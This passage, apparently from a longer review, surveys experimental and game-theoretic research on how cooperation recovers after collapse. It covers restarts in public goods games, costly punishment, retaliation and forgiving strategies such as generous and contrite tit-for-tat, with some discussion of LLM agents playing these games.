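In *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, Chaudhuri (2018) proposes that the pause before a restart makes people more hopeful about one another. 188 students in Auckland played in groups of four for twenty rounds, with restarts before rounds 11 and 16. Chaudhuri asked some of them at several points what they expected their groupmates to give. Among students whose groups stayed fixed between restarts, the expected contribution fell from 51% of the endowment before round 1 to 34% before round 10, then rose to 43% after the first restart. Their actual contributions rose from 25% to 39%.

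Expectations do seem to recover, and these are the beliefs that matter when a player decides whether cooperating is worth the risk. But the strategic account predicts the same rise, because players who see that others have a new reason to give will expect them to give more. Reshuffled groups can help distinguish this account from a general lift in mood, which should affect players in those groups too. Chaudhuri found no significant rebound there in either beliefs or contributions. Optimism apparently returned only where players had several rounds ahead of them with the same people.

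The rebound in contributions doesn't depend on players forgiving old partners or meeting new ones. Chaudhuri formed new groups at each restart and kept them fixed until the next. Among students in these groups who were not asked about their expectations, contributions jumped from 22% to 68% at the first restart and from 53% to 73% at the second. Andreoni's students also rebounded, though they stayed with the same partners who had let them down.

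The jump was 46 points among students who were not asked about their beliefs and 13 points among those who were. The question may have made students think harder about which choice paid best. If so, part of the usual rebound comes from people who have not thought the game through.

**Confusion about payoffs.** Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, tested whether confusion explains the rebound by changing who could benefit from a contribution. The rebound disappeared when players could gain nothing from a reputation for cooperating, as the strategic account predicts. But a rebound also appeared when people knew that their groupmates were computers. Giving to a computer helps nobody, so neither generosity nor a wish to repay others can explain it. When the computers' contributions followed a suitable pattern, the usual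 decline reversed and people gave more and more towards the end of the game. Burton-Chellew concludes that self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs together produce the restart effect, and that altruism plays no part.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, argue that confusion explains the decline too. Experiments normally show players both what their groupmates gave and what they themselves earned. A player who gives less may therefore be reacting to stingy groupmates or may have noticed that giving loses money. They separated the two kinds of information and concluded that learning to earn more matters more than reacting to others. This is hard to reconcile with the restart effect because, as Andreoni pointed out, people who have learned that giving loses money should still know it one minute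 later.

### How far confusion can go

Some people misunderstand the game, but researchers disagree about how many. In one experiment, players had to answer a quiz correctly before they could start, and afterwards at most 4% seemed confused. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of the players in one part of that experiment still got a different question wrong. The question was whether how much a player should give to earn the most in a given round depends on what the others give. It doesn't, because keeping everything always earns the most in that round. Players who answer yes may believe their choice can still influence the others before the round ends.

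In the same experiment, people also gave substantial amounts to computer partners, which Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out is hard to reconcile with a claim that almost everyone understood the game. They add that measured confusion depends on how the game is presented. In earlier research, people gave less to computers when the experimenters called contributions "donations" instead of "investments".

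Even so, confusion seems to explain only part of cooperation. Andreoni and Croson describe an experiment in which Andreoni paid players according to their rank within the group. Players then had nothing to gain from cooperating, even as a group, because raising everyone's score improves nobody's rank. Any remaining cooperation had to come from confusion. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least a third of contributions in the ordinary game, and a taste for cooperating accounted for at least 43%. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that gave players only limited information, because simple learning could not reproduce the usual decline.

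It is also hard to attribute the behavior of Ambrus and Pathak's experienced players to confusion, since they had played at least forty rounds. All sixteen in the session described above had stopped giving by the last round, and the players in the forecasting session predicted the decline quite accurately. Someone who misunderstands the payoffs should still misunderstand them in round ten. The computer experiment shows that some rebound can occur without any human partner, but not how much of the rebound in a human group has the same source. It seems most plausible that strategic giving explains most of the rebound in fixed groups. Confusion or habit would then account for weaker rebounds like the one among Andreoni's reshuffled students, who had very little to gain from influencing people they would probably not meet again.

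### Restarts over five years

All these experiments lasted an hour or two. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The groups, typically of five people who had chosen one another, took loans together and repaid them monthly. If a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to further loans. Each member therefore had reason to want the loan repaid, but also to want the others to pay as much of it as possible. A group that repaid well could take another loan and start again, usually with the same members and under the same terms.

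The researchers measured what share of each scheduled payment arrived within thirty days. Among groups that went on to another loan, this share fell by 0.64 percentage points from one payment to the next and rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began, so an average restart made up for six or seven months of decline. A second measure, based on how promptly a group paid anything, fell by 0.97 points a month and rose by 2.87 at restarts, enough to make up for only about three months.

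The rebounds grew larger with each restart because payments had fallen further beforehand; they returned to about the same level each time. Payments also fell faster after every restart. Each additional loan steepened the monthly decline by 0.31 points across all groups, and by 0.77 points among the groups that received five loans.

Sabin and colleagues offer a fourth explanation, that people's motivation wears off and a restart renews it. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members as becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues doubt that strategic play drove the decline. The number of loans had no fixed limit, and payments often rose in the last months of a loan, when a borrower looking ahead to the end would stop paying. Giving up after months of payments is also a poor strategy, because the group's members have spent their money and still lose their access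 to credit.

This is good evidence that cooperation can recover outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery came from starting again. Before each new loan, staff reminded the members of their duties and of what would happen if the group failed. The members also had new money, which may have made the first payments easier. Counting even a tiny payment as a sign of effort reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

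The lender also refused new loans to groups that had repaid badly, and only 197 of the 1,589 groups received five loans. The 4.24-point figure therefore comes from groups that had slackened but were still good enough to keep, and it is weak evidence of what a restart would do for a group that had collapsed. Complete collapse, in which everyone had stopped paying, occurred in only 3% of the groups covered by the interviews. In 63%, members had missed payments and later resumed, and much of this recovery happened in the middle of a loan, without any restart.

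### Adding a message

Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, asked what else might revive cooperation after it has decayed. They had 52 groups play a public goods game in three parts of twelve rounds, with contributions of up to 40. Some groups restarted at the beginning of each part. In others, a leader also sent the members a message.

| Average contribution (out of 40) | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
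|---|---|---|---|
| Restart alone | 19.3 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Restart and a leader's message | 19.6 | 26.6 | 29.3 |

The two sets of groups gave almost the same amount at first, but by the third part the groups with a message gave nearly twice as much as the others. Expert advice had no clear additional effect.

The restarts alone helped somewhat. Contributions usually decline within each part, so an average of 18.2 in the second part suggests that the groups recovered most of their original cooperation and then lost it again. But cooperation was a little lower the second time, much as the borrowers' cooperation declined faster with each loan. The message raised contributions well above their starting level, which no plain restart in this section did. It probably helped by giving all members the same reason, at the same moment, to expect more from the others. After a plain restart, each member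 has to guess whether the others will treat it as a new beginning. In Vespa and colleagues' study, first-round cooperation was near-perfect among students who could chat before each game, which fits this explanation.

Chaudhuri cites further evidence that restarts combined with exhortations can sustain cooperation over thirty rounds. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* compares recommendations and a newly added power to punish, each against a plain restart.

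### What a restart would be for AI agents

Unlike a person, an LLM agent in these games has no memory of earlier play except what the program puts into its prompt. "Starting again" could therefore mean three separate changes. The program could announce a new game and leave everything else in place, delete the record of earlier play, or give the agent new partners.

Announcing a new game comes closest to what Andreoni did. If strategic giving causes the rebound, the announcement should raise cooperation among agents that consider how many rounds remain. Huynh and colleagues' agents may be of this kind, since they moved towards defection at the end of ten-round games. The announcement should do little for agents that look only at the previous round, because in a collapsed group that round consists of defections.

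Deleting the record has no counterpart in the human experiments. If the program deletes it for every agent and the prompt is otherwise the same as at the beginning, the agents face the same situation in round 11 as in round 1. Agents running the same model will then cooperate as often as they did the first time, apart from chance variation. Cooperation will usually decline again if the agents or the rules caused the first decline. Deletion is more promising when the collapse began with an accident, such as one mistaken defection, because the accident may not recur.

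In the earlier example of a group with one permanent free-rider and three members who match the previous round's average, the free-rider would gain most from repeated deletion. If the record is deleted after the tenth round, each of the three starts again at 10 tokens and gives about 38 in total over the next ten rounds, instead of about 2. When all three give one token, each of them gets back 1.2 and so gains 0.2, while the free-rider gains 1.2. Over those ten rounds, each cooperator therefore ends up with about 7.5 tokens more than if nobody gave, and the free-rider with about 45 more. Deleting the record also removes the evidence of who had been free-riding.

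A fresh start would require deleting what the agents can see as well as what they remember. De Marzo and colleagues' agents stayed with an opinion without remembering anything. Similarly, an agent whose own record is empty will still see a group of defectors if the prompt lists everyone's last move. If only one agent's record is deleted, that agent may cooperate alone while its partners remember everything and defect. Experiments that shorten or replace an agent's history can test how much the record itself reduces cooperation.

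New partners helped Chaudhuri's students, who knew that their new group would stay together for five rounds. An LLM agent might gain less if its prompt still describes how earlier partners behaved. The agents in *SODE*, for instance, see anonymous totals from earlier matches, so a discouraging history can carry over into a new match. A new partner also differs very little from the old one if both are copies of the same model with the same kind of record.

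The borrowers' main problem may matter less for such agents, because the model in these experiments does not change between rounds and so can't grow tired of paying. A lengthening record could still alter its choices in other ways. The program can also repeat a reminder of the group's aims in every prompt with almost no extra effort, whereas the lender's staff had to meet each group again. The borrowers' faster decline after each restart is a reason to test whether an agent would respond to the hundredth reminder as it did to the first.

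AI agents also make the rival explanations easier to separate. An experimenter can announce more rounds while keeping the record and the partners, then delete the record while keeping the number of rounds, and compare how much cooperation rebounds each time. Expectations are easier to measure too. Chaudhuri's students behaved differently when they had to state what they expected, but with an LLM agent, the experimenter can ask a separate copy that has the same prompt, without disturbing the copy that is playing.

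## Does punishment restore cooperation after it has failed?

Cooperation usually declines again after a restart because free-riding still earns more than contributing. Punishment can change this by letting players spend some of their own earnings to reduce a free-rider's. Contributing may then become the better choice even for someone who cares only about money. In experiments with people, this has raised contributions from almost nothing to nearly the maximum. But punishment also destroys earnings, so a group can cooperate more and still end up poorer.

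### What punishment costs and why it deters

Economists call it costly punishment when a player gives up earnings to reduce another player's. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added it to the four-player game described earlier, with 20 tokens per player and a return of 0.4 per token. After contributing, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and the cost rose to 30 tokens for ten.

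In the earlier group of one free-rider and three full contributors, the free-rider earns 44 tokens and the others 24 each. If one contributor assigns the free-rider three punishment points, the contributor pays 4 tokens and is left with 20, while the free-rider loses 13.2 and is left with 30.8. The free-rider would have earned 32 by contributing everything, so three points are just enough to make free-riding the worse choice.

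If the free-rider contributes everything in the next round, each of the other members earns 8 tokens more. In a group that stays together, the punisher therefore more than recovers the 4 tokens spent on punishment. The other two contributors also gain 8 tokens each without paying anything, so each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. In a group that changes every round, the punisher gains nothing. The same is true in the last round of any game, so players who care only about their own earnings would not punish then and, reasoning backward, would not punish in any earlier round. Nobody would then fear punishment, and contributions would stay at zero.

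### Adding punishment after a collapse

Most experiments allow punishment from the start, which tests whether it can prevent cooperation from declining. Fehr and Gächter also tested whether it can restore cooperation after a decline. In two of their five sessions, students in Zurich played ten rounds without punishment and then learned that they would play a new ten-round experiment with punishment.

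| Average contribution (out of 20) | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed groups | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| Groups reshuffled every round | 2.0 | 13.1 |

Five of the six fixed groups ended at 19.5 or 20 tokens. One of them had gone from no contributions in round 10 to full contributions from every member in round 20. The sixth group ended at 10.5, with its members sharply divided.

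Contributions jumped in round 11, before anyone had punished anyone. Every fixed group gave more in that round than it had in round 1. Some of this jump may be the ordinary restart effect, since the students heard about the new experiment and the new rule together, and no collapsed group in the study restarted without punishment. But a restart doesn't explain why contributions then kept rising, since Ambrus and Pathak's restarted groups were back at zero by their tenth round.

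The students did punish players who gave little. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Punished players in these groups gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

Hintze and Adami's model implied that punishment should be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. The Zurich experiment shows no sign of this. The four fixed groups that could punish from the start ended their first ten rounds at 18.1 tokens, practically the same level that the other groups reached when they could punish after collapsing. Ten groups are too few to detect a small difference, but a large one should have been visible. One possible explanation is that a collapsed population in the model contains few punishers, while people who stopped giving only because others had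 stopped may still be willing to punish.

The recovery seems to last only as long as the power to punish. When the experimenters took this power away from the four groups that had started with it, contributions dropped at once and ended at 3.6 tokens. These groups hadn't collapsed before, so this doesn't directly test how long a recovery lasts. Still, after ten rounds of near-complete cooperation, the students had too little trust, or too little reason, to continue without the threat. This matters much more if punishment is meant as a temporary repair than if it can remain part of the rules.

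Earnings recovered more slowly than contributions. At first, groups earned less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, the advantage was about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones. The rise in contributions alone would have increased the fixed groups' earnings by about 41%, so punishment still cancelled about half of that gain.

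### Punishment compared with a plain restart and a message

*On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* includes the comparison missing from the Zurich experiment. Students in Auckland played in groups of four. Each student had 10 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to each member of the group. After ten rounds, some groups paused and then carried on as before. Others heard a message before each round urging everyone to contribute everything for the good of all. In a third set of groups, members could now punish each other, paying 1 token for each 10% they took from the target's earnings.

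Each student earned NZ$0.50 in a round if nobody contributed and NZ$1.00 if everybody contributed everything. In fixed groups, earnings after the change were as follows:

| Earnings per round (NZ$) | Round 11 | Round 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain restart | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Message | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Power to punish | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

For the groups without punishment, contributions can be calculated directly from earnings. After a plain restart, contributions fell from 44% of the endowment in round 11 to 10% in round 20. With the message, they fell from 90% to 36%. Contributions can't be calculated this way for the groups with punishment, because their earnings also reflect what they spent on punishing and lost to being punished. However, these groups earned no more than the groups that had a plain restart.

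In reshuffled groups, the first round of punishment was so expensive that students earned $0.39, less than if they had all contributed nothing and punished no one. By round 20 they were earning $0.78, more than reshuffled groups with the message ($0.67) or a plain restart ($0.55).

A second experiment followed groups for twenty rounds after the change and repeated the message only every fourth round. Earnings in fixed groups with punishment rose from $0.64 in round 11 to $0.75 in round 30, while earnings with the message fell from $0.97 to $0.62. Average earnings over the whole period were nearly equal, at $0.80 with punishment and $0.82 with the message. Groups that heard the message and also had a surprise restart after twelve rounds did best, averaging $0.90, although their earnings also fell, to $0.70 by the end.

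The message therefore suits a group with little time left, because it works immediately and with almost no loss. Punishment causes heavy losses at first, and the gains that follow depend on how long the group continues. Nobody in the experiment tried combining the two.

Punishment may have paid off sooner in Zurich because a token spent on it could take more from a free-rider there. The first punishment point took 4.4 tokens from a lone free-rider in Zurich and would have taken 2.5 in Auckland, while the punisher paid 1 token in both places. But a much larger experiment casts doubt on how much such differences matter.

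### When cooperation rises and earnings fall

In the worked example, the four members earn 116 tokens in total before any punishment. The three punishment points destroy 17.2 of these, counting both what the punisher pays and what the free-rider loses. The group recovers this loss only if the punishment leads the free-rider to contribute more. If the free-rider then contributes everything, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and makes up the loss in two rounds.

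Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured this balance across many kinds of game. They recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

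On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% of the endowment to 80% but reduced earnings. To compare earnings between games, the researchers scored them on a scale where 0 is what a group would earn with no contributions and 1 is what it would earn with full contributions. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. If punishing had cost nothing, contributions of 80% would have given a score of about 0.80, so punishment used up roughly a sixth of the possible gains from cooperation.

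Results varied widely around the average. In a second round of data collection, the researchers tested 20 new settings, each with 8 to 12 groups per condition. Punishment lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best.

Which of these happened depended most on whether players could chat, and punishment consistently worked better when they could. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about chat in their statistical model, its prediction errors grew by 60%. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether tokens started in the player's own account or in the shared pot, increased errors by 18%. Starting them in the pot made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw everything or nothing.

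Punishment also had better results in longer games, but only when players could communicate, and the improvement was smaller when they could see one another's earnings. Letting players reward one another helped too. Including the cost of punishing and the size of the penalty hardly improved the model's predictions, although Alsobay and colleagues warn that this may reflect a flaw in the model. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results, and the average forecast of each group was barely more accurate than giving the same middling answer every time.

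These groups all started fresh and contributed 73% even without punishment, so most had little cooperation to recover. A collapsed group has far more to gain, as the Zurich students did, but it also starts with more people to punish, so the average loss doesn't predict how punishment would affect it. The result on communication seems more likely to apply to collapsed groups, because a group that has stopped cooperating needs some way to agree on what it will now punish.

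### Retaliation and the punishment of cooperators

In both Zurich and Auckland, players didn't learn who had punished them, so they couldn't direct revenge at their punishers. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let punished players punish back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, an earlier version of the study, reports that cooperation declined in both fixed and reshuffled groups, and that players wasted their tokens in "costly confrontations".

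The earlier example helps explain the cooperators' caution. If the free-rider who received three punishment points returns three at the same prices, the contributor loses another 7.2 tokens and ends the round with 12.8 instead of 24. Even if the free-rider contributes everything in the next round, the contributor recovers only 8 of the 11.2 tokens lost. Without retaliation, those 8 tokens would have more than covered the 4-token cost of punishing. Contributors who expect retaliation therefore have good reason not to punish, and free-riders who anticipate this have no reason to contribute.

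Punishment also fails when it falls on high contributors. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that the extent of such punishment varies across societies and that it cancels the disciplinary effect of sanctions, according to the summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

A single misdirected punishment point can cancel the incentive to contribute. In the Zurich game, a free-rider who receives three points keeps 30.8 tokens. The same player would have kept only 28.8 if they had contributed everything and received one point.

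Some punishment of people who gave more than average is retaliation. A questionnaire after the Zurich experiment pointed to several possible motives for it. Some free-riders expected cooperators to punish them, so they punished the cooperators first. Others had been punished in an earlier round and took revenge on whoever seemed likely to have been responsible. Others just wanted to finish ahead.

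But in Zurich such punishment was light and didn't increase with how much the target had given, so contributing remained the safer choice. These groups differed from those Nikiforakis studied in that most punishment points went to low contributors and nobody could retaliate directly. Hiding the punisher's identity may explain only a small part of this difference. Alsobay and colleagues varied whether players could see who had punished them, and it wasn't among the features that mattered most. They suggest that communication may reduce arbitrary and retaliatory punishment by letting groups state what they expect of their members.

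Software agents could also be designed to limit feuds. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes learning agents that at first punish every defection, and punish worse defections more severely. If a partner's defections don't become less frequent, the agent punishes that partner less often. This reduces the agent's losses from punishment that isn't working, but a partner that keeps defecting through the early punishments would escape later ones.

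### How language models punish

In most experiments with LLM agents, punishment has been available from the first round. These experiments can show whether agents punish sensibly and whether the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, but not whether adding punishment would restore cooperation after it has collapsed.

In one of these experiments, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could join an institution where a token spent on punishment took three from its target and a token spent on reward gave the target one. In the human experiment on which theirs was based, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every language model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewarding doesn't reduce the group's total, since it only moves a token from one member to another, but it lets free-riders keep everything they gained by free-riding.

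The early reasoning models tended to free-ride. Agents running o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and those running o1-preview did so 51% of the time. The o1-mini agents also chose the institution with punishment in only 28% of cases, so they played most of the game without it. The groups had no earlier collapse to recover from, so when contributions among o1-mini agents fell to zero, the option to punish had failed to prevent a collapse rather than failed to reverse an earlier one.

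One result matches the human findings on welfare. In a single run, agents using o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average and punished almost as often as they rewarded. Each earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, came closer to the Zurich experiment. They simulated the same four-player game, with similar prices for punishment, using four language models and 268 combinations of model and wording. These groups also started fresh. Despite the threat of punishment, the share of decisions in which agents contributed something fell from 88.6% in the first three rounds to 79.2% in the last three. Agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than agents that hadn't.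 The agents also targeted punishment poorly, since 52% of punishments fell on agents that were already giving at least their group's average.

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of adding one sentence to every agent's description. With a sentence about being willing to spend "to make a point", punishments rose by 15.6 per game from the usual 6.7. The average contribution rose by about 1.5 tokens, but agents contributed 2.7 percentage points less often. With a sentence about giving roughly what one expects others to give, agents contributed 12 points more often and punished less. When told to take whichever option left them the most money, they contributed 78.6 points less often.

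A single instruction about how to contribute increased the frequency of cooperation more than tripling the amount of punishment did. However, the effects were fragile. When the researchers moved the sentence about matching others from the end of the description to near the beginning, it lost about two thirds of its effect.

Teo found something similar in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open model family. In comparable experiments, people give about 12 tokens more in the last round when they can punish than when they can't. The Qwen agents gave between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less. Three of the sizes tended to punish the highest contributors, and two of these already did so strongly in round 1, before there was anything to retaliate for. Agents that received punishment were also no more likely to punish in the next round, so the problem was poorly targeted punishment rather than retaliation.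 The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its groups still gained nothing from it.

Agents may also avoid punishing altogether. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* quotes an agent running the open model Mixtral that chose not to punish because punishment "may initiate a cycle of retaliation", much as Nikiforakis's cooperators held back. An agent's stated reason may not be what determined its choice. But in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated over their own rules in 30 trials and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred penalties imposed by the system or an overseer, under which no individual agent has to pay to punish another or face revenge for it.

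Even agents trained to work together may depend on enforcement. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in teams whose members all received the same reward. In its collective-action experiments, cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with the incentives and enforcement the agents faced.

A direct test of recovery would let a group of agents play until contributions had collapsed and only then allow punishment. To avoid the main weakness of the Zurich design, an experimenter could copy the collapsed group, including its record of play, then allow punishment in one copy and only announce more rounds to the other. Repeating this many times would separate the effect of punishment from the effect of a restart. Removing punishment later would show whether any of the recovered cooperation could last without it.

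## How much forgiveness returns two players to cooperation?

In a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defection only by defecting, which looks to the partner exactly like a new betrayal. The pair therefore needs some way to return to cooperation. Game theorists have worked out how quickly different rules of play restore cooperation, and how much a player following each one loses to a partner who never cooperates.

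### Five rules and one mistake

The best-known rule is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s, the second of which Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, have reconstructed. Four other rules are useful for comparison:

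- **Never forgive:** cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. This is the strict rule described earlier.
- **Generous tit-for-tat:** play tit-for-tat, but after a defection by the partner, cooperate anyway with a fixed probability, here 1/3.
- **Contrite tit-for-tat:** keep track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and returns to good standing by cooperating. Defect only when in good standing with a partner in bad standing.
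- **Win-stay lose-shift:** repeat the last move after earning 3 or 5, and switch after earning 0 or 1. In practice, this means cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

Suppose two players who follow the same rule have been cooperating, and player A then defects by accident. With C for cooperate and D for defect, and A's move listed first, play continues like this:

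| Both players' rule | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never forgive | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players fall into a feud in which each punishes the other's last punishment. Until another mistake occurs, they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can either end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. Over a long game with repeated mistakes, both players cooperate in only a quarter of rounds, and the average falls to 2.25, according to a formula in Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because each feud then lasts longer. Molander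 (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that even very rare errors badly damage tit-for-tat, and that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage.

With generous tit-for-tat, player B has a 1/3 chance of overlooking A's mistake, in which case both players return to cooperating. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of overlooking the retaliation. The pair therefore has a 1/3 chance of recovering in each round and needs three rounds on average.

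Contrite tit-for-tat recovers faster because A accepts one round of retaliation without striking back. But it works only if the players agree on what happened. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A retaliates and thinks the retaliation is justified. B sees an unprovoked defection, and the two begin the same feud as a tit-for-tat pair. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay lose-shift recovers from both misread and mistaken moves. They also describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that is stable and recovers from both kinds of error.

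### Leaving settled mutual defection

Recovering from a collapse is different from correcting one mistake. Suppose two players have both defected for a long time, then both adopt one of these rules while still remembering their past moves. Two players who never forgive will keep defecting. Two tit-for-tat players will too, because each copies the other's last move, which was a defection.

Two win-stay lose-shift players recover from mutual defection in one round. Each has just earned 1, which counts as losing, so both switch to cooperation. Recovering from a single mistaken defection takes them longer, because it leads to a round of mutual defection before they both cooperate again.

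Two generous players each cooperate with probability 1/3. Both do so with probability 1/9, neither does with probability 4/9, and only one does with probability 4/9. If only one cooperates, the pair is in the same position as after a single mistake, three rounds from recovery on average. The expected number of rounds N therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (4/9) × 3 + (4/9) × N,

which gives N = 4.2.

Whether contrite players return to cooperation depends on whom they blame. If both accept that they have been defecting without excuse, both are in bad standing and both cooperate in the next round. But if each believes that the other defected first, each considers itself in good standing and keeps defecting, because it sees its own defections as justified. Contrition is much less dependable after a long collapse than after one mistake, because players are especially likely to disagree about blame after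 a long collapse. An LLM agent that sees only the previous round couldn't apply the rule properly in either case, because that round's two moves don't show whether a defection was justified.

The time to recover has to be weighed against what a player loses to a partner who always defects:

| Both players' rule | Recovery from one mistake | Recovery from mutual defection | Rounds in which a constant defector exploits the rule |
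|---|---|---|---|
| Never forgive | Never | Never | The first only |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never | The first only |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 rounds on average | 4.2 rounds on average | One third |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 rounds | 1 round if both accept blame, never if each blames the other | The first only |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 rounds | 1 round | One half |

These recovery times assume that both players use the same rule and make no further mistakes. Players with different rules can still recover if one of them is generous. A generous player paired with a plain tit-for-tat player returns to mutual cooperation in 8 rounds on average. A win-stay lose-shift player with the same partner never does. It cooperates while tit-for-tat defects, then defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, then both defect and the cycle repeats.

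### The limit on generosity

A player who forgives too often gives the partner a reason to defect. Let q be the probability of forgiving a defection. The payoffs are T = 5 for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone.

A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the partner loses R − S = 3. The defection therefore brings no net gain on average if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

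The partner could also defect in every round, earning qT + (1 − q)P on average. This is no better than steady cooperation as long as q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2. A safe level of generosity has to meet both conditions, so the limit is

q = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/3.

This limit removes the incentive to defect, but it doesn't protect a generous player from a partner who defects regardless. Against such a partner, a player who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 a round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. The defector averages 2.33, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A win-stay lose-shift player averages only 0.5 against the same partner, while the defector averages 3, the same as from cooperating. If the game might end after any round, defecting against win-stay lose-shift is strictly better than cooperating,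 because the payoff of 5 comes before the payoff of 1. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore find that win-stay lose-shift is not stable with the standard payoffs, however likely the game is to continue.

The limit of 1/3 also assumes a very long game. If another round follows each one with probability δ, the partner may escape retaliation because the game ends first, and the limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). At δ = 0.75, it is 1/9. Two players who forgive at that rate need nine rounds on average to return to cooperation after one mistake, but the game lasts only four rounds on average. When δ is below 2/3, no amount of generosity is safe. Random forgiveness is therefore useful mainly between players who expect to deal with each other for a long time.

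### The best rule depends on the partner

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the forgiving rules in games where players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to such errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better when they had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

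Wu and Axelrod found that win-stay lose-shift was not robust. But in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund had reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulations where better-scoring strategies spread and new ones appear at random. The two results are compatible if the rule does well among other cooperators and badly among defectors, as its losses to a constant defector suggest.

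Boerlijst and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations like these, starting from populations in which everyone always defected. With a payoff of 5.5 for defecting alone, 79 of 100 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. The other 21 settled on a related rule, Remorse, or its relatives. When the payoff for defecting alone was 3.5, contrite rules took over in 71 populations and win-stay lose-shift in 20. The remaining 9 got stuck alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

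So cooperation can grow out of universal defection, and contrition seems good at making this happen. But these populations escaped because new strategies kept appearing over a million or more time steps, which doesn't help two players who can't change partners. The simulated players also never misread a move, and misreading is contrition's main weakness.

### Punishments that both players would rather skip

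So far, the players have followed their rules mechanically, but if they can talk, they may prefer to abandon them. The rule of never forgiving deters cheating with the threat of permanent mutual defection, but Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that carrying out this threat hurts the victim as well as the cheat. After a defection, the victim could propose to forget about it, and both players would be better off if the cheat agreed. A player who expects this has little reason to fear punishment and so may cheat.

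Farrell and Maskin's solution is to require that a plan never lead the players to a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of it. They call such a plan weakly renegotiation-proof. This requirement rules out a return to mutual defection as the punishment for breaking off mutual cooperation, but it allows a punishment in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects, after which both go back to cooperating.

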